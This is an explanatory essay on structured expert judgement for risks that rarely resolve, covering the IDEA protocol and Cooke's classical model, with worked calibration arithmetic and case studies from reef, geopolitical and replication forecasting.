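# Structured expert judgement for risks whose outcomes rarely resolve

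## What structured expert judgement is and what it assumes

Structured expert judgement is a set of methods for getting numerical estimates from experts and combining them under rules that the organisers document and fix in advance. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a number nobody knows, such as the spread of a radioactive plume after a reactor accident, the long-term survival of patients on a new cancer therapy, or the chance that a foreign pest establishes itself in Australia. The experts give probabilities or ranges, so the combined estimate shows how uncertain they are as well as what they expect.

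Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, would use expert judgement only where other data are insufficient or inappropriate and the chances of collecting more are limited. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, reserve it for questions where relevant science exists but nobody can measure the quantity itself in practice. This excludes the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and the existence of God, on which no measurement bears. It includes lethal doses for humans, which toxicologists do not test on people, though they have data from other species. It also includes the behaviour of a toxic plume 50 km from its source, which engineers cannot practically measure, though they can measure the plume at 1 km.

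A best guess is not enough for this purpose because it doesn't show how far the truth may plausibly lie from it. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) gives the example of a firm choosing between investment programmes. If a large enough loss would bankrupt the firm, expected profit is a poor guide, and the directors need to know the probability of such a loss under each programme.

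### Surveys, committees and documented procedures

In *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* (2008), Cooke and Goossens sort expert studies by their goal. One goal is a census, which describes the spread of opinion in a field. They quote guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission under which an outlier on a panel of five might carry a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, because so few colleagues share the view. This weighting is sensible for describing a community's opinions, but rather odd for estimating a quantity, since the outlier may be right. A second goal is political consensus, for which organisers fill a panel with equal numbers from each stakeholder group and weight them equally.

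Cooke and Goossens aim for what they call rational consensus. The parties agree on a method before they know its result, then accept that result as the group's answer, though no member has to believe it personally. The aim is not to make the experts agree because, as Goossens and Cooke explain, there would be no large uncertainty to quantify if they did.

Much of the expert input to real decisions does not meet this standard. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, which appraises new treatments for the UK's health service. The reviewers found some form of expert elicitation in 23 of the submissions, but found specific detail on the method in only four of the appraisals.

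Researchers disagree about how much structure a protocol needs to count as structured expert judgement. Soares and colleagues require only that it be written beforehand and then followed. Hanea and colleagues also require more than one expert, no unstructured round-table discussion, and questions whose answers someone could at least hypothetically check. Hanea and Nane (2021) report in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that a stricter school calls a protocol "structured" only if it tests its experts on questions with known answers.

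### The vocabulary, with one example

A target question is one the study is meant to answer and whose answer nobody can yet check. A seed question, or calibration question, tests the experts on something they do not know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. In the plume case, the width at 50 km is a target question, and the width at 1 km could be a seed question.

Suppose three experts estimate a plume's width at 1 km. Each gives three percentiles. A percentile is the value below which the expert puts a stated share of the probability. If Expert A's 5th percentile is 150 metres, A sees a 5% chance that the plume is narrower than that. The 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% credible interval, a range that the expert thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

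| Expert | 5th percentile (m) | 50th percentile (m) | 95th percentile (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 230 | 400 |
| B | 240 | 250 | 260 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 3,000 |

A field trial then gives a width of 280 metres. B is the most accurate in the everyday sense, because B's best estimate (the middle value) is off by 30 metres, compared with 50 for A and 120 for C. B is also the most informative, because B spread the probability over the narrowest range. But the true width lies outside B's interval, and B gave only a 5% chance to any width above 260 metres. C's interval contains the true width but would be almost useless for planning an evacuation.

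None of this shows who is well calibrated, because calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur, which can only be assessed over many questions. A 90% interval should miss the true value one time in ten, and this may have been B's one miss. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert expects one answer below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. If B's intervals missed on 12 of the 20, B would be badly overconfident, even if B's medians were close to the true values.

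Roger Cooke, who devised the best-known scoring system in the field, has a practical reason for scoring calibration and informativeness but not the distance between an estimate and the truth. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview with him, he asks how anyone would add an error in colony-forming units of bacteria to an error in micrograms of nitrogen per litre. Counting how often the truth falls in each part of an expert's range avoids the problem because the count has no units. Cooke also calls calibration "statistical accuracy", which is an unfortunate name because B in the example is statistically accurate but may give estimates very far from the truth.

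Some procedures let experts choose their own level of confidence. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that an expert who claims 70% confidence on ten similar questions in this format should capture the truth in seven of them.

Many questions about catastrophe are about whether an event will happen, and the expert answers with a single probability. Cooke and Goossens's *Procedures Guide* distinguishes these from questions about a long-run frequency. For example, rain tomorrow is an event, while the share of 20-degree days on which it rains is a quantity that can take any value from 0 to 1. The distinction matters for scoring because a single yes or no is very weak evidence on whether 10% was the right probability.

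### From reactor safety to a forecasting tournament

The field began with nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to Nuclear News (2021), he proposed in 1972 to use diagrams called fault trees to trace the chains of component failure that could lead to an accident, and to add up the probabilities of those chains. Goossens and Cooke call his 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, the first study to use expert judgement extensively.

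The work by Rasmussen's team was a beginning in documenting expert judgement more than in method. In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke credits the team with publishing the raw expert data, which exposed very large differences between the experts, but complains that the choice of final distributions was hard to follow. In *Expert opinion*, Bedford and Cooke (2012) describe the data as coming from unstructured surveys.

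Later nuclear studies tightened the procedure, partly under pressure from reviewers. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a large safety study that had to repeat its elicitation after peer reviewers strongly criticised the first attempt, which relied mainly on in-house experts and project staff. For the second, the organisers trained the experts, interviewed them individually and documented the results, collecting about 1,000 probability distributions from about 40 people. Reviewers received it much better, which supports its credibility but doesn't show whether the distributions were accurate.

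Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology from the late 1980s and set it out most fully in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The model added a test of the experts. Analysts score each expert on seed questions and give the better scorers more weight on the targets. The name comes from an analogy with classical hypothesis testing. In 2008 Cooke and Goossens reported on 45 panels with 521 experts and some 67,000 judgements, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 further studies since 2006.

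The IDEA protocol began separately, with requests from the Australian Government for help with biosecurity decisions. Its name stands for "Investigate", "Discuss", "Estimate" and "Aggregate". Experts answer privately, discuss the answers and answer privately again, and then the analyst averages their answers. Researchers around a biosecurity risk centre at the University of Melbourne tested individual steps in ecology, conservation and public health. According to Hemming and colleagues, they then tried the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that started in 2011 under IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five teams competed to forecast hundreds of geopolitical, economic and military events, according to *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012). The organisers worded the questions to resolve (receive an observed answer) within a few months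 to a couple of years.

Two other procedures are common in the same literature. In the Delphi method, experts answer over several rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, and the answers are usually expected to converge. In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), experts first judge alone. A facilitator then leads them in trying to agree on the probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing them.

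### Cooke's four principles

Rational consensus needs a method that people with opposed interests can accept before they see the result. Cooke proposed four conditions for such a method, and Cooke and Goossens restate them. Scrutability, or accountability, means that reviewers can inspect all the data, including the experts' names and assessments, and reproduce the results. Empirical control means that analysts check the quality of the experts' numbers empirically. Neutrality means that the method encourages experts to state their true opinions and does not bias the results. Fairness means that nobody judges the experts before processing their answers.

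Fairness has evidence behind it. Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between how well people judge uncertain facts and their credentials or recommendations from colleagues. An analyst who gave eminent experts extra weight would be relying on something not known to predict good judgement.

Cooke claims only that the four conditions are necessary. Someone can accept them all and still reject the classical model, but Cooke holds that they must then explain to others which further condition it violates. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some in the field do not consider the classical model an appropriate method, but they know of no critic who has named such a condition.

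Empirical control matters most, and it depends entirely on seed questions. Hanea and Nane say that one of the model's main assumptions is that performance on the seeds predicts performance on the targets. This assumption can fail. According to Cooke and Goossens, scores on general-knowledge questions do not predict scores in an expert's own field, so the seeds have to come from that field. The type of task may also matter. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

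Some critics doubt that seeds can represent targets. Cooke replies in *Building on Foundations* by asking whether you would give equal weight on the targets to an expert who was well calibrated and informative on the seeds and one who was massively overconfident. Few people would. But reluctance to ignore a score is weaker support for using it than evidence that the score carries over to the targets, and Cooke accepts that whether it does is an empirical question.

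Cooke and Goossens say that if nobody can find suitable seeds, rational consensus is out of reach and the analyst should fall back on a census or a political consensus. This rule is uncomfortable for forecasts of catastrophe, since it would reduce many published estimates to descriptions of what a group of people think.

### Three ways a question fails to resolve

Some questions never resolve because their wording is vague, and better drafting cures that. Three other obstacles remain however well the analyst writes.

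The answer may become known only long after the decision that depends on it. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel in November 2019 estimating the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. This is the mildest case, because the analyst can score the experts on similar questions that will be answered sooner, such as the vaccination figures that the World Health Organization was due to publish that December.

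The event may be too rare for its record to show which expert is right. Suppose two experts put the yearly probability of some accident at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The probability of a century without the accident is about 90% under the first estimate and about 99% under the second, so a hundred years without one would barely help us choose between them, although one is ten times the other. The Melbourne centre had looked at this kind of problem before the tournament, in a review of methods for extreme risks that CEBRA's *Expert judgement* summarises. The centre concluded that quantitative analysis should support such evaluations even where data are poor, but that the most effective strategies give preference to qualitative reasoning in the final conclusions.

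Some outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecast. If a question asks whether humans will go extinct, the only answer anyone could observe is no. Forecasters who cared about their record would do best to give a probability of zero whatever they believed, because every score would be computed in a world where the catastrophe had not happened. Waiting longer does not solve this problem, although it helps when answers come late and, very slowly, when events are rare.

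IDEA and the classical model both earned their reputations on questions free of these obstacles, and their claim to be more than organised opinion rests on three conditions. The discussion round in IDEA exists largely so that experts can share and cross-examine evidence. Calibration means little without a good number of answers to count, and performance on seeds is worth measuring only if it says something about the targets. For technological catastrophe, each condition becomes an open question:

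1. Can the experts put their evidence in front of one another?
2. Do enough questions resolve, and soon enough, to tell good forecasters from bad ones?
3. Do the seed questions resemble the target questions closely enough for success on the first to predict success on the second?

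## How an IDEA elicitation is run and how well it has done

In an IDEA elicitation, experts answer questions privately, hold a discussion, and then answer privately again. In their practical guide, Hemming and colleagues say that the experts can take part by email and that an analyst could do the arithmetic by hand. They allow two weeks to four months for preparation, and another two to six weeks for one group to answer up to 30 questions.

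### Recruiting the experts and getting a first answer

Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 participants. Research on group size has found only small gains beyond 6 to 12 people, so they recruit more partly to allow for dropouts. They count anyone who can understand the questions as an expert. Since credentials don't predict good judgement, a stricter test could exclude knowledgeable people for no benefit. The organisers try instead to vary the group by age, gender, cultural background, education and specialism. They use these traits as proxies for differences in how people think about the problem, since people who think differently make different mistakes.

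Each question has to specify the place, the date, the units and the method of measurement. At least two specialists, preferably from outside the group, check the drafts for ambiguity.

At an inception meeting, usually a conference call, the organisers explain why they need expert judgement and how the procedure works. Participants may consult any source and anyone outside the group, but they must not consult one another until the discussion begins. This restriction stops one person's mistake from spreading through the group before anybody notices it. Participants then have about two weeks to answer on their own.

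The organisers do best to hold back background material, such as last year's figures, until this first round is over. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If every expert starts from the same supplied figure, their estimates may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

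This advice comes partly from a study of the Great Barrier Reef by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, in which some questions came with past data. Comments from some participants suggested that they had just extended the trend in those data. This is a reasonable way to forecast an ordinary year, but it would fail if conditions departed sharply from the past. The team recommended supplying background only at the discussion stage. Participants can still look up figures themselves in the first round, but they are less likely to all find the same ones.

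### Questions about quantities and questions about events

For a quantity, such as a number of starfish or a river's discharge, each expert gives four answers in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

The bounds come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to anchor on it. Naming a low and a high value makes experts look for evidence in both directions. The word "plausible" discourages bounds too wide to be useful. Confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to be outside the interval than inside it, which experts rarely believe.

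In the fourth step, the organisers let experts choose their own confidence level instead of asking everyone for a 90% interval, because an earlier experiment, which Hemming and colleagues cite, found that letting them choose reduces overconfidence.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, experts give only three answers: their lowest probability, highest probability and best guess. A fourth question would ask for a probability of a probability, such as how sure they are that the chance of a coup lies between 5% and 20%. Most people find this hard to answer, and it is unclear what the answer would mean for a one-off event.

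The same difficulty affects the bounds. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that bounds on the probability of a one-off event can be criticised for lacking a clear operational definition. They ask experts for bounds mainly because thinking about the extremes should improve the best guess, and they base most of their scoring on the best guess alone. This limits what a reader can take from a published range of, say, 1% to 10% for a catastrophe, since the range could not be shown to be wrong whether or not the catastrophe happened.

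Neither format gives a full probability distribution. The four-step format doesn't define the best guess, which might be the expert's mean, median or most likely value. These can differ widely when the distribution is skewed. An analyst who wants to use the classical model's scores therefore has to ask for fixed percentiles, which many experts find harder, especially by email.

### Putting the intervals on one scale

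When the first answers arrive, the analyst checks them for slips, such as tonnes entered as kilograms or a lower bound typed in the wrong box, and asks the experts about anything that looks like a mistake. The intervals are still not comparable, because one expert may have claimed 60% confidence and another 95%. The analyst converts them all to the same level, usually 80% or 90%, with two formulas:

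lower = B − (B − L) × (S/C)

upper = B + (U − B) × (S/C)

B is the best guess, L and U are the expert's lower and upper bounds, C is the expert's stated confidence, and S is the confidence level the analyst wants.

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 10, a highest value of 40 and a best guess of 20, with 60% confidence, and the analyst wants an 80% interval. S/C is 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower bound moves from 10 to 13.3 below the best guess, which puts it at about 6.7. The upper bound moves from 20 to 26.7 above the best guess, which puts it at about 46.7. If the formula produces an impossible value, such as a negative number of starfish, the analyst cuts the interval off at the nearest possible value.

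The formula is a convenience and doesn't follow from any theory of how uncertainty is distributed. If the expert's uncertainty on each side of the best guess followed half a bell curve, moving from 60% to 80% confidence would put each bound 1.52 times as far from the best guess, giving an interval of about 5 to 50. For experts who claim more than 80% confidence, the formula instead leaves intervals wider than a bell curve would.

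Hemming and colleagues report that fitting curves makes little difference to the graphs or the later discussion. They also tell experts to change the converted interval in the second round if it doesn't match what they believe. This works only if experts check their converted intervals closely, because analysts may later score those instead of the intervals the experts first gave.

### Discussion and the second answer

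Each expert now receives any comments that people sent in and a graph for every question, showing each person's best guess and interval under a codename, along with the group average. The discussion can happen by email, on a web forum, by telephone or at a workshop. Email is cheap and lets people in different countries take part, but some arguments end before they are settled. Workshops cost more and usually make participants more willing to accept the result.

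The facilitator picks out answers that differ widely and asks for the reasoning behind them. One suggested prompt is "What could occur that would lead the estimates to be high (or low)?" The discussion is meant to bring out evidence that only some of the group have seen, make people consider how they might be wrong, and get them to agree on what the question means, though they don't have to agree on an answer.

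Hanea and colleagues cite reviews in which Delphi panels, whose members have no direct contact, converged without necessarily becoming more accurate. When experts discuss their answers directly, a senior or forceful person may sway the others. IDEA guards against this mainly by keeping the second answers private and anonymous, so participants can ignore a confident colleague, or abandon a position they defended an hour earlier, without anybody knowing. If the experts still disagree, the analyst averages their answers anyway and reports each one alongside the average.

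The guide illustrates this with a question about crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. Experts forecast how many starfish a survey of Rib Reef, on the Great Barrier Reef, would find per two-minute tow (a boat slowly pulls surveyors over the reef while they count). The group's mean forecast fell from 10.16 before discussion to 0.32 afterwards, and the survey found 0.14.

Only three members of the group changed their answers, and one of them, codenamed LouLou, accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In the first round, everybody else gave a best guess of 0.50 or less. For the mean to be 10.16, LouLou must have guessed about 50, even if the group had only five members. The first-round median would have been 0.50 or lower, so using it instead of the mean would have removed most of the error without a discussion.

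A median can't show whether the person who gave an outlying estimate knows something the others don't. A group can find out through discussion, as participants did by email in the reef study, which used the same question. One participant withdrew a guess of 60 as a mistake, apparently a slip, and replaced it with 0.6. Another had wrongly thought that the reef was further north, closer to the advancing starfish, and lowered a guess to 4 after checking.

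The improved answer could still have misled a reef manager. The Australian Institute of Marine Science treats 0.22 starfish per tow as the start of an outbreak, and the group's final mean was above that threshold although the true figure was below it.

### Averaging the answers

Analysts usually take the arithmetic mean of the experts' lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. They leave out experts who dropped out after the first round. They keep outliers unless a value is plainly impossible, on the grounds that outliers should be dealt with in the discussion.

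Averaging the experts' intervals is easy to explain to participants, but it handles disagreement badly. If one expert gives an interval of 0 to 10 and another gives 90 to 100, the averaged interval is 45 to 55, a range that both experts consider unlikely and that is no wider than either original. Fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and averaging the distributions would give a result that covers both ranges and so shows that the experts disagree.

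Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the bounds performed poorly compared with averaging fitted distributions in two large re-analyses of past expert panels, which used data from up to 73 studies. They still recommend averaging the bounds until there is more research, because it is quick and requires no assumptions about the shape of anyone's uncertainty. It would be a poor choice for questions on which experts differ by factors of a hundred, because the extent of their disagreement may be the panel's most useful finding.

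### The Great Barrier Reef study

The three main tests of IDEA all used questions whose answers already existed or arrived within about a year, since the researchers needed answers to score the participants. The results therefore concern short-term questions about fairly familiar things.

For the reef study, the team invited 305 people and randomly assigned the 76 who completed the first round to eight groups. The team asked 14 questions about the coming months. Half were about living things, such as coral disease and the coral trout catch, and half were about physical conditions, such as water temperature and wind speed. The exercise took five weeks and ended in early April 2016 with 58 people still taking part. The correct answers became known between May and October.

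One question, about how many turtles would be found stranded, never resolved because the methods for collecting and reporting the figures changed unexpectedly during the survey. The results are based on the other 13 questions.

To compare accuracy across questions with different units, the team rescaled the answers to each question so that the lowest best guess became 0 and the highest became 1. The error on a question was then the absolute value of log₁₀((x + 1)/(b + 1)), where x is the rescaled truth and b is the rescaled guess. Errors range from 0, for a perfect guess, to about 0.3. When the truth is at the bottom of the range, an error of 0.042 means the guess missed by about 10% of the range, and an error of 0.027 means it missed by about 6%.

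| | Error before discussion | Error after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group (5 to 9 people) | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| All 58 people pooled | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Averaging a small group's first-round answers improved accuracy more than discussion did: it reduced the typical error from 0.042 to 0.032, and discussion then reduced it to 0.027. Combining the answers of all 58 people brought no clear further gain, which supports the advice to keep panels small. After discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals.

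Well-calibrated 80% intervals should capture the truth on 10 or 11 of 13 questions. Before discussion, the typical individual's intervals and the typical group's intervals both captured it on 9, so averaging had not improved calibration. After discussion, the typical group's intervals captured it on 10, and they had not widened.

Participants typically revised their best guess on only 3 of the 13 questions and their interval on 7. When individuals did revise a best guess, they typically moved closer to the truth about two times in three. Group averages moved closer only 52% of the time. The groups still became more accurate on average, so the helpful changes must have been larger than the harmful ones. We would expect this if discussion mostly works by catching a few big mistakes.

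One weakness of the scoring is that the most extreme guess sets the scale for each question, so a single guess of 60 starfish makes the difference between 0.14 and 0.5 almost negligible. Hemming and colleagues recognised that the scores are a poor guide to practical importance, so they also set a threshold for a meaningful change on each question. On 12 of the 13 questions, more individuals improved than got worse, and on 10 of them the median improvement was above the threshold.

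The study also supports setting low entry requirements for participants, since neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated usefully with accuracy in the relevant subject. The clearest difference was between men and women. The median woman's 80% intervals contained the true value 81% of the time and the median man's 61%, although the women's intervals were somewhat wider. Yet when asked to name experts, participants named 85 men and 37 women. The nominations may reflect the proportions of men and women in the field, for which the team had no figures.

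The study's main gap is the lack of a control group. Every participant who gave a second answer had seen the first-round results and had access to the discussion, so some of the gain may have come from being asked to think again.

### The geopolitical forecasting tournament

The IARPA tournament was a longer test, on questions about events. Over four years, 150 people using IDEA answered at least one of 155 questions, working in groups of about ten. One question asked whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Most questions resolved within 12 months.

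The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)², or 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

Hanea and colleagues found that most participants had a better average score after discussion than before it. Most also gave narrower ranges. Across participants, the width of the ranges had little relationship to accuracy, so a group's greater confidence after discussion doesn't show that it knows more.

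The website recorded what people did during the discussions. Among participants who had answered at least 20 questions, those who posted more comments, and who shared and read more material, had clearly better scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as support for the value of discussion, but the support is weak. Conscientious forecasters may both post more and forecast better, which would produce the same correlation even if posting had no effect. Activity was not significantly related to the width of the ranges. The team suspects that people became more confident from seeing one another's ranges rather than from anything said in the discussion.

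A standard objection to letting experts talk is that their errors become alike and no longer cancel out when averaged. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), in *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, examined whether discussion makes group estimates less reliable. In the tournament data, the correlation between group members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. This is reassuring, but the forecasters had no particular stake in the answers. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of discussion would survive in groups whose members want status or have reasons to guard information.

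Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that IDEA did well in the tournament against a plain average of forecasts and against a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs and the price serves as the probability. Weighting people by their past performance improved the group forecasts further. But some results were not statistically significant, and the team warns that the study may have been too small to detect some important effects.

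As in the reef study, no group answered twice without a discussion, so the four years of forecasting also leave it unclear what caused the improvement.

### Predicting which research findings replicate

In the third test, people judged published research. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-day workshop in Rotterdam, part of the repliCATS project, where five groups of five people assessed 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Most participants were graduate students or early-career researchers in psychology. For each claim, they estimated the probability that a repeat of the study would find a statistically significant result in the same direction. They had about 15 minutes to read and answer alone, then about 15 minutes for discussion before answering again.

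Other researchers had already run the repeat studies, so the team knew the results, which participants were not supposed to know. The team removed ten claims that had attracted media attention and kept the outcomes from the facilitators. They also told participants to stay out of a discussion if they were confident they knew the result. These precautions are sensible but depend partly on participants' honesty about what they remembered.

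The average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). In the projects that supplied the claims, prediction markets were right on between 71% and 86% of claims, and simple surveys on between 58% and 86%. IDEA was therefore near the top of the range, but the comparison is rough. Wintle and colleagues used only claims with large, sensitive repeat studies, whose results are more dependable, and they suggest this may partly explain IDEA's accuracy.

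The evidence on discussion is more direct because the team compared each person's two answers to the same question. Of 625 estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. Estimates that improved moved by an average of 13 percentage points, and those that got worse moved by 11. Across all the estimates, the average net movement was about 3 percentage points toward the truth.

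Average Brier scores fell by 0.03, and 20 of the 25 participants improved. This team used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 1, on which always answering 50% would score 0.25. Participants' averages before discussion ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25, so the improvement was modest but worthwhile for 15 minutes of discussion. Again, the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without discussion.

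Participants' written reasons suggest that the discussion, and not just a second look, changed their estimates. One person cut an estimate from 70% to 50% after learning in the discussion that the reported sample size did not match the statistics. Another went from 75% to 40% after hearing evidence against the study's premise and learning that the researchers had run several tests on an existing data set. People who rated their own expertise lowest improved the most. They may have learned from better-informed participants, but they may also have had more room to improve.

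Anyone in the group could check a point like the sample-size mismatch, because they all had the paper. Other evidence was harder to check. One participant said she had seen the same pattern several times in her own data. A colleague called this remark "really influential", although the others had to take it on trust.

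## How the classical model scores experts

An IDEA panel usually gives every participant's final answer the same weight. The classical model instead weights experts by their calibration and information scores on seed questions. The information score measures how narrowly an expert concentrates probability.

### Choosing the seed questions

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by type and domain. A question is either a prediction, whose answer will become available only after the elicitation, or a retrodiction, whose answer is already on record. It comes from either the same domain as the target questions or an adjacent one.

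| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain as the targets | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent domain | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a study that used the most desirable kind of seed question. Nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species arriving by ship had done to the Great Lakes of North America. The 13 seed questions asked for 2006 figures, such as the weight of fish landed commercially and the number of days people spent sport fishing. US government agencies published these figures only after the experts had answered. Some of the target questions asked for the same figures for 2025. Others asked what the figures would have been if the species had never arrived, which nobody can observe.

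Hanea and Nane suggest basing retrodictions on confidential reports of past Salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces. These seeds are in the same domain as the targets if the targets are infections in those provinces, but only adjacent if the target is the number of infections nationwide. Sometimes only adjacent seeds are available. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species in which it was new. No data on that pairing existed, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

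Predictions have the practical advantage that nobody can look up the answers. If the seeds are retrodictions, a facilitator should be present, in person or on a video call, while each expert answers, and any background reading must leave the answers out.

Seeds also shouldn't test memory, because an expert who happens to remember a figure will do well without having judged any uncertainty. Colson and Cooke point out that experts do no better than anyone else on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. A good seed makes experts weigh several sources of uncertainty together, as the target questions do.

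A question can come from the right field and still fail this test. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of space debris whose target questions were about the amount of debris over the next ten years. The seed questions were about how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in individual years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens count this choice of seeds as a failure because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

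Hanea and Nane want seeds in exactly the same format as the targets, because skill at one type of task may not carry over to another. If experts give percentiles of a quantity for the targets, they should do the same for the seeds. Cooke also proposed a version of the model for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seeds and analysts have rarely used it.

Cooke first recommended eight to ten seeds, however many targets there were. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 for a study with up to 35 targets and at least a full day's workshop, though they base this on experience rather than research. Most of the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 that Colson and Cooke analysed used ten. Good seeds are hard to find, and Cooke and Goossens report that experts tire after two hours.

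### From three percentiles to a distribution

An analyst can calculate the calibration score from the percentiles alone. The information score requires a full distribution, so the analyst has to decide how to spread probability between and beyond the percentiles.

The analyst first sets the outer limits by finding the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and, for a seed question, the true value. The analyst then extends this interval at both ends, usually by 10% of its length. The resulting intrinsic range is the same for every expert on the panel.

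In the plume example from the first section, C gave both the lowest percentile value, 20 metres, and the highest, 3,000 metres. Extending this 2,980-metre interval by 10% at each end gives a range from −278 to 3,298 metres. A plume can't have a negative width, so the analyst should cut the range off at zero. Hanea and Nane note that Excalibur, the standard software for the model, can't do this, so the analyst has to make the correction separately. For percentages, the natural range is 0 to 100.

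The second step is to spread the probability evenly within each of the four intervals that the percentiles create. Suppose an expert gives 5, 15 and 25 as the three percentiles of a percentage:

| Interval | Probability | Probability per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 to 15 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 15 to 25 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 25 to 100 | 5% | 0.07% |

Spreading the probability evenly within each interval adds as little as possible to the expert's three numbers. The resulting density jumps at each percentile, which no expert is likely to believe literally, but a smooth curve would add detail that the expert never gave and might not agree with.

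When the experts' answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, the analyst spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale instead. On an ordinary scale from one in a million to one in ten, 90% of the range lies above one in a hundred, so an even spread would barely distinguish between small values. Hanea and Nane say that the choice of scale has no theoretical basis and that analysts can check whether it affects the results.

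The construction also requires the three percentiles to have different values, none of them at either end of the range. Experts who think a percentage is tiny may give 0% as their 5th percentile, which leaves no room for the 5% of probability below it. The analyst should explain the problem and ask again. If that doesn't help, analysts usually shift the figure by a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸.

### The calibration score

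For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares of true values in the four intervals, from lowest to highest, are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts where the answers to the M seed questions actually fell and calls the observed shares s. The mismatch between them is

statistic = 2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

where Σ means adding up the four intervals and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty interval contributes zero. If the observed shares equal the expected ones, every logarithm is zero and so is the statistic.

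Suppose the shares for ten seeds are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so that one answer fell below the expert's 90% interval and one above it. Each outer interval contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069. Each inner interval contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The four contributions add up to 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89.

Even a calibrated expert will rarely match the expected shares exactly, so the analyst needs to know how large a mismatch chance could produce. With many independent questions, a calibrated expert's statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth). The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the expert's statistic. A statistic of 0.89 gives a score of 0.83, which means that a calibrated expert would do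 at least this badly about 83% of the time, not that the expert has an 83% chance of being calibrated.

| Answers in the four intervals, out of ten | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The first row shows the best possible result with ten seeds, which oddly belongs to an expert whose 90% intervals missed twice. An expert who missed once, the expected number for ten 90% intervals, scores only 0.68. The expected number of answers in each tail is 0.5, which nobody can achieve, and the formula treats one miss on each side as closer to that than one miss on one side and none on the other. According to Hanea and Nane, a perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds.

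The expert in the last row was clearly overconfident, as six of the ten answers fell outside the expert's intervals. Hanea and Nane describe this expert's score as on the order of 10⁻², but the formula gives 0.0018.

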